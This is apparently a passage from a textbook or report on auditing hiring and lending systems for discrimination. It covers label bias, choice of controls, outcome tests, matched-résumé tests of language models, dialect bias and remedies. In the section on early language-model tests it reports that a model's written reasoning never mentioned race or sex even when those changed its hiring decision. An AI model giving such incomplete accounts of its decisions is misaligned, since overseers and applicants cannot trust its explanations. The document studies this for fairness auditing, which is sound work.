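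The false negative rate happens to be correct here because the managers' prejudice did not depend on district, so the B applicants they hired were spread across the town in the same way as the qualified B applicants they rejected. Suppose instead that they had filled their 200 B places with all 100 qualified northerners and 100 southerners. The developers' model would still select only northerners, and its false negative rate for B would be 50% when measured against past hires, although the true rate would still be 80%.

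How much *label bias* ends up in the scores depends on how much the inputs reveal about group membership. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) derives a formula in which the added bias equals the label bias multiplied by the difference in how strongly the inputs suggest each group. The managers' records put qualified B applicants 40 points below qualified A applicants. The probability of belonging to A, estimated from district, averages 68% for qualified A applicants and 32% for qualified B applicants, a difference of 36 points. Multiplying 0.4 by 36 gives about 14 points, the gap between the groups' average scores of 0.67 and 0.53.

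The COMPAS figures have the same weakness. They are based on new arrests, and Chouldechova notes that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If the police catch a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, some of the white "false positives" did reoffend, and policing explains part of the difference between the base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The incompatibility theorem holds for any set of labels, but whether it applies to actual reoffending in Broward County depends on unrecorded crimes.

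### Proper and improper controls

Organisations often respond to a disparity by saying that the groups differ in other ways. An auditor can check this with a regression that compares people who are alike in certain respects, called *controls*. The choice of controls can determine the result. In the hiring example, the gap between equally qualified A and B applicants disappears once the auditor also controls for district. But the model harms B applicants through its use of district, so this control hides the bias the auditor is looking for.

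Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, describe two opposite mistakes. Omitting a relevant factor can make fair decisions look discriminatory, as when a lender considers payment history but the auditor's data don't contain it. Controlling for an unjustified factor can make discriminatory decisions look fair, which is called *included-variable bias*. Their example, from the legal scholar Ian Ayres, is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, in which workers challenged a high-school diploma requirement. A regression that controlled for diplomas would probably have shown a smaller racial gap, because it would have removed the effect of the requirement they were challenging. Likewise, a study of redlining that controlled for neighbourhood would find no racial discrimination.

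A control is proper if differences in it would justify different treatment and if the bias under investigation has not affected how it was measured. In the hiring example, qualification meets both conditions. A performance rating from the same prejudiced managers would fail the second, even though performance is relevant to the job. Criminal history is harder to judge. Among COMPAS defendants who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, the current charge and the number of prior offences, they were still 1.72 times as high. Some of that reduction is legitimate if prior offences reflect behaviour, but some is included-variable bias if police recorded Black defendants' offences more readily.

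Many variables are partly a proxy and partly relevant. A postcode may reveal race and also help predict repayment, and an auditor who must either include it or leave it out will go wrong either way. Jung and colleagues propose *risk-adjusted regression*, which takes three steps:

1. Use everything known about each person, including group, to estimate the outcome that properly matters, such as the chance of repaying.
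2. Compare the groups' decision rates among people with the same estimate, with no other controls.
3. Calculate how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to overturn the result.

A postcode then counts only as far as it predicts repayment. Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon. The gaps were substantially larger than those from an ordinary regression that controlled for every available variable.

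The method's first step needs a trustworthy outcome. If the auditor in the hiring example estimated merit from the managers' past hires, qualified A applicants would get an estimate of 0.8 and qualified B applicants 0.4, and the lower estimate would seem to justify rejecting B applicants. The method also doesn't check whether the decision-maker could have obtained better information. In the college example, a northerner has a 72% chance of passing the practical test and a southerner 48%, whichever group they belong to, so the method would find that the employer treats people with equal prospects equally, even though the employer could have tested each of them.

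### Acceptable and unacceptable routes

*Causal path analysis* makes the reasoning behind the choice of controls explicit. The auditor draws a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it influences, then traces every route from group to decision and asks whether each is acceptable. The hiring example has no direct arrow from group to decision, because the model does not take group as an input. The only route runs from group to district, because the town is segregated, and then from district to decision. In *Griggs*, the route ran from race to diploma to the better jobs, and the Supreme Court rejected it because the diploma had little to do with the work.

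The classic case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, examined 12,763 applications. Berkeley admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women, which was 277 fewer women than equal rates would have produced. But when they looked for the departments responsible, they found only four with a significant bias against women and six with a significant bias against men. The six largest departments show how this can happen, in figures from Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*:

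| Department | Admission rate: men, women | Number of applicants: men, women |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62%, 82% | 825, 108 |
| B | 63%, 68% | 560, 25 |
| C | 37%, 34% | 325, 593 |
| D | 33%, 35% | 417, 375 |
| E | 28%, 24% | 191, 393 |
| F | 6%, 7% | 373, 341 |
| All six | 45%, 30% | 2,691, 1,835 |

Half of the men applied to A and B, which admitted most applicants, while more than nine in ten of the women applied to the other four. If both sexes had applied to the six departments in the same proportions, Freedman and colleagues calculate, the rates would have been 39% for men and 43% for women. Across the whole campus, Berkeley admitted 60 more women than it would have if each department had treated its applicants alike. (Writers often add that someone sued Berkeley over these figures, but *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) reports that the court case does not exist.)

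The diagram for Berkeley has two routes from sex to the admissions decision, one direct and one through the choice of department. Controlling for department blocks the indirect route and leaves the direct one, which shows little sign of bias against women.

Even that finding rests on the assumption that the men and women who applied to a given department were equally qualified, which Bickel and colleagues said would be enormously difficult to test in practice. If only exceptionally able women applied to engineering, an equal admission rate there would have been unfair to them. The comparison could also be distorted by a factor that influences both the choice of department and the decision, such as whether an applicant lives in California. Men and women in the same department might then differ in how many are Californian, even if men and women overall do not, and comparing them would mix the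 effect of residence with the effect of sex.

Statistics alone can't settle whether the second route is acceptable. Bickel and colleagues thought that women's earlier education had steered them towards crowded fields, and they cleared the admissions committees of bias. The same figures would appear if some departments had a reputation for treating women badly, or if the university had given fewer places to the subjects women preferred. Controlling for department is therefore appropriate when an auditor is asking whether the committees treated men and women alike, but not whether the university gave women a fair chance.

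### Outcome tests

The economist Gary Becker proposed a test that needs no controls. If a lender demands more of one group, the members of that group who get loans should repay more often. In the earlier lending example, loan officers were stricter with the second group. 81% of the first group's borrowers repaid, compared with 90% of the second's, so the test correctly suggests that the second group faced a stricter standard.

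Ideally, the auditor would compare the people in each group who only just met the lender's cutoff. Usually the auditor has only the average repayment rate for everyone accepted, and the averages can differ even when the cutoff is the same. Jung and colleagues imagine a bank that lends to anyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying. Its white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance, and its Black applicants either 99% or 50%. White borrowers will repay 95% of the time and Black borrowers 99%, which looks like a stricter standard for Black applicants although the bank applied the same one. Statisticians call this problem *infra-marginality*. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) used data from 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the problem could produce misleading results.

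In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) offer a remedy that needs only each group's selection rate and success rate. Their test indicates discrimination only if the lender approves a group less often *and* its borrowers repay more often. In the bank example, the test would also require checking whether the bank approved Black applicants less often.

The proof assumes that one group makes up a larger share of applicants at each higher chance of repaying. Under a common bar, that group would be approved more often and repay more often. A group that is approved less often but repays more often must therefore have faced a higher bar. The assumption can fail when one group's prospects are easier to judge. In one of Gaebler and Goel's examples, a lender with a single 50% bar approves 50% of one group, of whom 62% repay, and 38% of the other, of whom 67%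 repay. The test would wrongly indicate discrimination. The assumption held approximately in their data on lending, law students, reoffending and police stops. In simulations based on those data, the test was almost always right when it indicated discrimination.

They then applied it to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies in 2022. Because a search is a burden, the signs are reversed, so discrimination means that officers search a group more often but find contraband less often when they do. The test indicated discrimination against Black people at 33 agencies and against Hispanic people at 32, and was inconclusive for nearly all the others. The ordinary outcome test would have suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people.

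An inconclusive result does not rule out discrimination. The prejudiced managers in the hiring example hired A applicants at twice the rate of B applicants, but everyone they hired was qualified, so the success rates are equal and the test is inconclusive. The managers discriminated by rejecting qualified B applicants, not by requiring higher qualifications of them. The test is also inconclusive for COMPAS, which flagged Black defendants more often, but those it flagged also reoffended slightly more often than other flagged defendants. Like every other measure that uses outcomes, the test fails if the outcomes are biased.

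### An outcome test that includes rejected cases

Outcome tests normally cover only the people selected, because nobody knows how the others would have done. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) uses a setting where outcomes can be seen for both accepted and rejected work. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, publishes its rejected submissions, and many of them later appear elsewhere. The study covers 10,416 papers from 2019 to 2025 whose reviewer scores were borderline, which left the decision to an official called an area chair.

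At equal scores, chairs accepted papers with no author from a top-25 computer science institution less often by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. If the chairs had held these papers to a higher standard, both the accepted and the rejected ones should have done better afterwards than comparable papers from prestigious institutions. The researchers tested this with measures such as citations, novelty and, for rejected papers, the standing of the venue that eventually published them. Their 27 tests also covered authors' countries and sex. After correction for the number of tests, none gave evidence that chairs held the group they accepted less often to a higher standard.

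But the gap was 3.4 points among papers whose authors a chair could have identified from a preprint already online, and only 0.2 points among the rest. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that chairs may have used the authors' institutions to judge quality. If institutions accurately predicted quality, papers at the margin would turn out equally good in both groups and an outcome test would find no difference, even though ICLR hides authors' names from its reviewers to prevent this kind of judgment. Outcome tests have the same limitation in lending and hiring. A lender that used race as an accurate predictor of default could pass an outcome test while still treating people differently because of their race.

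## Testing with matched inputs, including tests of language models

An auditor can test directly for different treatment by checking whether a decision changes when the applicant appears to be of another race. In a *matched-input test*, the auditor submits pairs of cases that differ in one respect and compares the outputs. The auditor only needs to be able to submit cases and read the results, so the test requires neither outcome data nor access to the model's workings.

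### Fictitious résumés

Social scientists developed the method to test people for bias. In a *correspondence study*, they send employers or landlords applications from people who do not exist and compare the replies. Researchers and government agencies have done this for at least fifty years, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024).

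In the best-known study, published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with résumés that carried either distinctively Black or distinctively white names. Résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters repeated the test on a much larger scale in 2022, in the experiment with 108 American companies that Bommasani's team later used for comparison. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate in that experiment by 2.1 percentage points, while *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* gives 1.6 points for comparisons within the same employer and occupation.

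Age and disability are worth testing as well as race. Keita and colleagues cite a review of studies from 2005 to 2020 which found that employers discriminated against older and disabled candidates at least as severely as against ethnic minorities.

An employer who receives the same résumé twice will become suspicious, so these researchers had to vary their résumés and send each company only a few. Someone auditing software can submit the same résumé hundreds of times, changing only the name.

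### Building and running a test

1. *Choose the trait and the signals for it.* The auditor should use many names for each group, because any single name may have associations of its own.
2. *Make the pairs.* Real applications for the job in question are the best starting point. A simple program can confirm that the two versions differ only where they should.
3. *Randomise the rest*, including which name goes on which résumé and, if the system compares candidates, the order in which they appear.
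4. *Submit every version with the same settings.* The auditor should also submit some cases twice without any change, because language models can answer the same request differently.
5. *Count the pairs in which the decisions differ*, separately for each direction, and compare the scores as well.

A version with no name is a poor substitute for either input in a matched pair. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless ones and found that some models rated the named résumés lower, whichever group the name suggested, while others rated them higher.

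Only pairs in which the two candidates receive different decisions contribute to the gap in advancement rates. Gao and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles, each with one white name and one Black name. The model made the same decision for both candidates in 22,628 pairs, advanced only the white candidate in 953, and advanced only the Black candidate in 443. The advancement rate was therefore 2.12 percentage points higher for white candidates (953 minus 443, divided by 24,024).

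If names made no difference, the 1,396 split decisions should divide about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from that. With *b* split decisions in one direction and *c* in the other, the statistic is

(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Here it is 186.

The same reasoning gives the sample size. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, the auditor needs roughly

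8 × *d* ÷ *g*²

pairs, where *d* is the share of pairs with different decisions and *g* is the gap. If 6% of pairs differ and the gap is 2 points, that comes to 1,200 pairs. To detect the difference between selection rates of 50% and 48% in two separate groups of applicants, the auditor would need about 9,800 people in each. Pairing saves so much because the two candidates in a pair have the same qualifications. A pilot of a few hundred pairs will give a rough value for *d*. Several pairs sent to the same job advertisement count for less than the same number sent to different ones, since their results tend to resemble each other.

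### What the test finds in the hiring example

Suppose an auditor submits matched pairs of qualified applicants, first to the prejudiced managers and then to the model with its original cut-off of 0.5. The table gives the share of each version that gets hired:

| Difference between the two versions | Managers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Group A or group B, same district | 80%, 40% | No difference |
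| North or South, same group | No difference | 100%, 0% |
| Group A or group B, each with a typical mix of districts | 80%, 40% | 80%, 20% |

A test that changes only the group detects the managers' bias but misses the bias in the model that learned from them. Changing the district flips the model's decision for all 1,000 qualified applicants. An auditor who varied only names or the stated group would therefore pass a model that gives a qualified applicant from B a quarter of the chance of one from A.

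Gaebler and colleagues make the same point about a system that deletes names and pronouns before it rates applicants. Such a system would pass a name test automatically, but other details could still reveal an applicant's group. When they removed names, pronouns, titles and colleges from real applications for teaching jobs, a simple statistical model could still predict race and sex quite accurately from what was left. Some systems, such as the game-based pymetrics models that Bommasani and colleagues studied, have no names to change.

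The district test has a limit of its own. It establishes that district decides who gets the job, but not whether it should.

### Changing several traits together

In the last row of the table, the auditor changes the group and also draws a district at random in that group's actual proportions, which are 80% North for A and 20% North for B. Varying the two together comes closer to how applicants actually differ, and it lets the auditor detect the harm without first guessing that district is the cause.

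Keita and colleagues built such bundles for 2,484 anonymous résumés. They turned each résumé into twelve applications, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. The versions differed in name and title, pronouns, a line about affiliations and languages, and a few descriptive phrases, with words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, based on research on how referees tend to describe each sex. Five language models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once in the role of a senior expert with fairness training. In both roles, all five models gave the men's versions average salaries 1% to 2.8% higher than the women's.

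Changing several cues together doesn't show which of them matter. For 300 of the résumés, the researchers therefore paired men's names and pronouns with the "female" phrases, and women's names and pronouns with the "male" phrases. The "male" phrases raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role tested. The male name, title and pronouns raised it detectably in only four, and in those four they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. A test that changed only the names would have missed much of the difference. But some of the phrases, such as "business leader", could reasonably count as information about the candidate, so the full gap isn't a pure measure of sex bias.

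Critics of matched tests object that nobody can change a person's race while holding everything else fixed. Race affects where people grow up, which schools they attend and what their parents name them. A résumé with a distinctively Black name and the address, college and clubs of a typical white applicant describes an unusual person, not the same person with a different race. Keita and colleagues cite research showing that people also infer education, income and citizenship from names.

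Critics correctly object that a matched-input test measures the effect of a signal of race, not of race itself. The result is still useful because a recruiter who has only a résumé learns an applicant's race through such signals. If changing them changes the decision, the recruiter has treated two equally qualified applicants differently because of them. The objection is stronger when a test finds no difference, because the system may disadvantage the group through the traits the auditor held fixed. Deciding what to hold fixed takes the same judgment as choosing controls in a regression, and auditors should justify it in their report in the same way.

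### Early tests of language models

A language model learns to predict the next word from a vast amount of text, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions. An employer can give it a *prompt* made up of a job description, a résumé and a request for a rating. The developers in the hiring example selected each input, but a language model receives the whole résumé and can draw on any association between names, places, phrases and people in its training text. An auditor therefore cannot list its inputs and check each for proxies, which makes testing from outside more important. Three studies from 2024 and 2025 reached conflicting results.

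*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three *embedding models*, which convert each document into a list of numbers so that a computer can rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. The researchers put different first names on more than 500 résumés in nine occupations and checked which ranked in the top 10%. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. White men's names did better than Black men's names in every combination of model and occupation.

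The 85.1% often quoted in news reports and later papers is a share of statistical tests, not of hiring decisions, and does not measure the size of the gap. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reanalysed the data for one of the three models, comparing white men with Black men. The average impact ratio was 0.763, with individual cases ranging from 0.042 to 1. The ratio fell below 0.8 in 55% of cases, and below 0.67, a threshold the paper derives from statistical significance, in 21%. Because each ratio divides the lower selection rate by the higher, whichever group is lower, chance alone would also keep the average below 1.

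The result also depended on the choice of names. White names are more common than Black names in the United States, and Wilson and Caliskan first used white names that appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large collection of text. When they switched to white names that were as rare as the Black ones, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. Matching names by frequency separates the effect of race from that of rarity, but names with realistic frequencies are closer to what applicants would experience. An audit that used only one set could have reported strong bias in favor of either group, depending on the set.

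Gaebler and colleagues used real applications from 801 people who had applied for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, including transcripts of their video interviews. They changed names, pronouns and titles to suggest different races and sexes, replaced colleges with ones that didn't suggest either, and asked eight chat models to rate each applicant from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. For GPT-3.5, the pattern held when they reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, added an instruction to follow federal discrimination guidelines, or replaced the district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

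Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that such stability was unreliable. In a simple set-up where the prompt warned against discrimination, the gaps were close to zero. They then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, three leading models of the time (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) recommended interviews for Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for white candidates with the same résumé. Asking the models to reason in writing before deciding removed the gap, but adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Across all the set-ups, the gaps were up to 12 points and always favoured Black and female candidates.

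The researchers suspected that Meta's language about diversity was causing the gap, but the gap stayed about the same after they deleted it. They also tested résumés that had no names but mentioned an alumni network. Open models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. This gap shrank when the researchers suppressed the models' internal representation of race, which suggests that race accounted for much of it, although a college can also signal other things.

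Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed any of this. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped with the candidate's apparent race or sex. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

### Tests from 2026

Gao and colleagues ran the same test on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They gave each model a job posting and one short profile and asked it to answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 points, close to the gap among human employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.9 points, while most later models favoured women, one by 5.8 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or sex.

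The researchers suggest that later training first reversed the bias of the early models and then moved them toward neutrality. One model from 2023 is weak evidence for the reversal, and several of the newest models still favoured Black names. There is stronger evidence that an auditor who assumed current models share the prejudice of older ones, or of human employers, would look for the wrong gap. Favouring Black or female candidates is also different treatment because of race or sex.

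A small average gap can hide many changed decisions. The model with the largest racial gap, Llama-3.1-8B, gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. Roughly 2,180 of those favoured the Black name and 1,460 the white name, so most of the differences cancelled out, leaving an average gap of 3 points. Some of these answers may have differed only because the name changed, regardless of race. An auditor can check this by replacing one white name with another and counting how often the decision changes.

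The bias a test finds can depend on the question as well as the model. When Keita and colleagues asked for salaries, GPT-4o-mini suggested $899 more on average for the male versions. But in the study by Gao and colleagues, no model from 2024 or later significantly favoured men for interviews. Törnberg (2026) found a similar split within one study, *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*. He gave 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, short biographies that differed only in the name and asked 39 yes-or-no questions about each person. All 19 were more likely to call someone with a Black name hireable, by 3 points on average, but 18 were less likely to call that person self-disciplined, by 6 points on average. A recruiter who asks for a hiring recommendation and one who asks for a personality summary could therefore get opposite biases from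 the same model.

### Dialect

Names are the most obvious signal of race in a text, so developers are likely to have tested for bias based on names. The way a person writes can also signal race. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested this with African American English, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak and that has its own consistent grammar.

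Researchers adapted the *matched guise* method from linguistics, in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. They showed language models passages in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race, and compared what the models predicted about the writers. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*. The models more readily attached words such as "dirty" and "lazy" to writers of African American English, even when the passages had the same meaning. Using larger models or training on human feedback, which developers use to curb openly racist answers, did little to reduce this bias and sometimes made it worse. The models also matched these writers with less prestigious jobs.

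The problem persists in later models. Törnberg wrote 15 short personal introductions in both dialects with identical content. All 19 models were less likely to call the writer hireable when the text was in African American English, by 30 points on average, and the difference was statistically significant for 14 of them. The same models had favoured Black names. He suggests that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to test for and left the rest. This fits the figures, but the study did not examine how developers trained the models. An auditor who tested only names could conclude that such a model treats Black applicants well.

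The format of the task also affects how much bias a test finds. Kondapally and colleagues asked three models to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap between the dialects was larger when a model rated both tweets together than when it rated each alone. A system that ranks candidates against each other could therefore show more dialect bias than one that scores them separately, and an auditor who tested only separate scores would underestimate that bias.

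Part of the explanation may lie in the probabilities that models learn to assign to text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) measured the probabilities that six models assigned to different continuations of a text. All six assigned higher probabilities to standard English, even when the preceding text was in African American English. But when the models had to choose between two written continuations, one of the six, Gemma-3, usually chose the one in African American English.

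None of these dialect studies used real job applications. Many people switch to standard English when writing a résumé, so the effect on résumé screening may be much smaller than 30 points. The risk is greater when a model reads interview transcripts, chat messages or answers that applicants type quickly.

### What an employer should test

These studies differ in the models, names, questions and surrounding text they used, and changing any one of them can change the size of a gap or reverse it. A published result for a model is therefore weak evidence about a product that uses the same model with another prompt. An employer that plans to use a language model should test its own set-up:

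- *The whole prompt*, with the real job description, company text and instructions about how many candidates to accept, on the exact version of the model that it will use.
- *The output that staff will act on.* If recruiters see a ranked list, the test should produce ranked lists, with the order of the résumés randomised.
- *Résumés from its own applicants*, with identifying details removed, at the cut-off it will apply.
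- *Signals other than names*, such as addresses, colleges, clubs, graduation years (for age), career breaks and dialect. Keita and colleagues cite a study in which awards related to disability lowered GPT-4's ranking of a résumé.
- *Changes that should not matter*, such as a second name from the same group or the same request sent twice, to show how much the output varies anyway.

Before it sees any results, the employer should decide how large a gap it would act on. With so many signals and outputs, some differences will be statistically significant by chance, so the corrections for multiple tests apply here as well as to selection rates.

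### Testing a single decision

Matched-input tests usually give an average over many cases, but a rejected applicant wants to know about their own. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes a method that takes two queries per decision. The auditor lists the inputs that are protected attributes or known proxies, submits the applicant's case unchanged, and then resubmits it with every listed input set to the advantaged group's values. If the applicant fails the first time and passes the second, the listed inputs changed the outcome.

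Barach tried this on the Adult census data, using a model that predicted high earnings as a stand-in for a hiring system. The listed inputs changed 8% of decisions, and 0.9% of all decisions were rejections that would otherwise have been acceptances. One person scored 28.1 and failed, but scored 66.3 with sex, race and age reset. The method also uses a simpler model, fitted to the scores, to estimate how much each input contributed. For this person, it attributed about 10 points to sex, 7 to age and 5 to race, which accounts for only 22 of the 38 points between the two scores. An applicant could rely more safely on the two scores than on this breakdown.

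The paper reports that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest score changes would find 55% of the harmed applicants, compared with 6% if reviewers chose cases by group membership. The comparison is less impressive than it looks because Barach defines a harmed applicant by the same two queries, so anyone who has run them already has the full list of harmed applicants.

The test was also easy, because Barach built the models and gave them the protected attributes as inputs, which most employers remove. Correcting every flagged decision raised the impact ratio for women from 0.078 to only 0.449, because education and working hours, which Barach treated as merit, also correlate with sex.

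In the hiring example, an auditor who lists district would change each qualified southerner's district to North, see the score rise from 0.48 to 0.72, and identify all 500 people whom the model wrongly rejects, 400 from B and 100 from A. An auditor who lists only group would get 0.48 both times and tell all 500 that the decision was sound.

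## Changing the system, testing it again and monitoring it in use

Once an auditor has found a disparity and traced its cause, the organisation can choose a remedy that addresses it. Remedies differ in when they require information about group membership. The timing matters legally because using a protected attribute to decide about an individual is usually disparate treatment.

| Fault | Remedy | Where it uses group data |
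|---|---|---|
| The label misses what the organisation wants to know | A better label | Only to check the result |
| One input stands in for group | Remove or adjust the input | To find the input and train any adjuster |
| Past decisions favoured one group | Reweight the training records | In training |
| Many inputs cause the disparity together | A fairness constraint, or a search among models | In training or in choosing a model |
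| The cut-off excludes capable people | A different cut-off | At decision time, if groups get separate cut-offs |
| No change makes the system acceptable | Withdrawal | Nowhere |

A better label removes the cause of the problem, as it largely did when researchers trained the health-cost algorithm to predict illness instead of spending. But new labels can take years to collect, so organisations often try other fixes first.

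### Dropping a variable and the cost in accuracy

Developers often object that a fairer model will be less accurate. The employer in the hiring example can check this by deleting the district variable and retraining the model. The managers hired 600 of the 1,000 qualified applicants, so the retrained model gives every qualified applicant a score of 0.6, which is above the cut-off of 0.5. The employer then selects 500 people from each group, and the impact ratio rises from 0.25 to 1.

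Accuracy is the share of all 2,000 applicants whom the model classifies correctly, and it depends on what counts as correct:

| | With district | Without district |
|---|---|---|
| Judged against past hires | 81% | 80% |
| Judged against true qualification | 75% | 100% |

The old model makes 380 mistakes when judged against past hires, and the new one makes 400. All 400 of the new model's mistakes involve qualified people whom the managers turned away. Its accuracy on this test is one percentage point lower because it no longer copies the managers' prejudice. Developers who test a model only on the managers' records would see only the first row of the table and conclude that making the model fairer had made it worse.

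In the college example, the first row is true because the label records who passed a sound practical test. Suppose the employer has 500 posts. Using district, it hires 500 northerners, of whom 360 can do the job. Without district, it has to pick 500 of the 1,000 certificate holders at random, and on average only 300 of them can do the job. Removing district therefore equalises selection rates, but the employer hires about 60 fewer capable people.

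It could avoid that loss by giving everyone the practical test, though the groups' selection rates would again differ. When someone says that fairness reduces accuracy, an auditor should ask which label they used to measure accuracy and how much it would cost to get better information about applicants.

### Adjusting a variable instead of removing it

Deleting a variable also removes any legitimate information it provides. Sharma suggests that a lender could instead trim the length of credit history, so that very long histories no longer reveal which applicants are old but the variable still helps to predict repayment.

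Sharma's *adjuster* extends this idea to any variable that reveals group membership. This separate model uses an applicant's other inputs to calculate a correction, which the lender adds to the revealing variable. The adjuster is trained to reduce the highest concentration of group members in any region of the variable, with a penalty for large corrections. The developers need group data to train it, but the lender doesn't need that data to score an applicant.

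Sharma measured predictive performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. In artificial data, adjustment brought every flagged variable below the test's threshold. When the variable was a strong predictor, adjusting it avoided 68% to 90% of the AUC loss that deleting it would have caused.

A test on Californian census data used education to help predict income. Among people without a high-school diploma, about 29% belonged to the census category "some other race", compared with about 12% of everyone. One version of the adjuster cut the highest share to 16% and kept about three quarters of the AUC gain from education. Adding enough random noise to reach a similar share removed the entire gain. The gain was small to begin with, since deleting education lowered the AUC only from 0.896 to 0.887.

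The correction depends only on inputs that the lender's main model also receives, so a flexible model could learn to subtract it and recover the original variable. These results do not address that weakness. Sharma limits the claim to what one variable reveals by itself and relies on disparate-impact testing to catch what variables reveal in combination. It is also unsettled whether the law permits this use of group data in development.

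### Reweighting, constraints and cut-offs

*Reweighting* makes some training records count more than others. A common scheme weights each record by the number of records its combination of group and label would have if the two were unrelated, divided by the number it actually has. In the hiring example, the managers hired 400 people from A and 200 from B, but would have hired 300 from each if hiring were unrelated to group. So each hired A applicant gets a weight of 0.75 and each hired B applicant gets 1.5. Each rejected A applicant gets 1.17 and each rejected B applicant gets 0.875.

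A model trained on the weighted records scores qualified northerners 0.67 and qualified southerners 0.56, compared with 0.72 and 0.48 before weighting. Everyone qualified now passes the cut-off, and the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer has only 500 posts and recruiters work down a ranked list, they will still hire the same 500 northerners, and the ratio will be 0.25. The auditor therefore has to repeat the test on the output that recruiters use.

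A *fairness constraint* requires training to keep a chosen difference between groups, such as the gap in selection rates, below a limit while minimising errors. A model whose only inputs are qualification and district can equalise selection rates among qualified applicants only by treating both districts alike. A model with hundreds of inputs has other ways to equalise them, such as giving credit for traits that are merely common in the disadvantaged group, which does not help members of that group who lack those traits.

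The employer can change the cut-off without retraining the model, and can lower it to 0.45 for everyone without group data. If it lowers the cut-off only for group B, it accepts 400 qualified southerners from B but rejects 100 from A with the same score. That is disparate treatment, and since 1991 Title VII has expressly barred employers from using different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

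Reweighting and constraints use group data only during development, which makes their legal position less clear. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers about how American lenders handle this. Many lenders think the ban on disparate treatment rules out any use of group data in building a model. They keep the data with a separate compliance team, and at some firms the developers cannot see the test results. One engineer said colleagues had been told to change a model but not what was wrong with it.

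Some lenders have begun to relax this separation. One lets its developers run an automatic test that estimates a model's bias, but limits how often they can run it because it fears that repeated runs would amount to using race indirectly. Interviewees said regulators had never fully approved many of the newer methods, so firms kept to older and probably less effective ones. In Europe, Article 4a of the AI Act permits some processing of sensitive data to correct bias, but a model built that way must still comply with discrimination law.

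### Removing race and sex from a language model's activations

An employer that screens résumés with a language model cannot remove a variable by deleting a column of data. Telling the model not to discriminate is easy, but the résumé tests with realistic company details showed that this is unreliable. Karvonen and Marks therefore changed the model's *activations*, the numbers it calculates at each layer while reading a text.

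1. They ran the model on artificial texts that signalled different races or sexes and averaged the activations for each group.
2. The difference between two groups' averages gave a *direction*, a pattern of numbers along which the model separates, for example, Black from white people.
3. While the model read a real résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction, at every layer and every word or word fragment.

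Four open models had shown gaps of up to 11 percentage points favouring Black candidates when the prompt included Meta's company details. After the change, the gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5, including in tests with another company and a highly selective job. The directions, which the researchers had derived from more explicit signals, also worked on résumés that revealed race only through a college.

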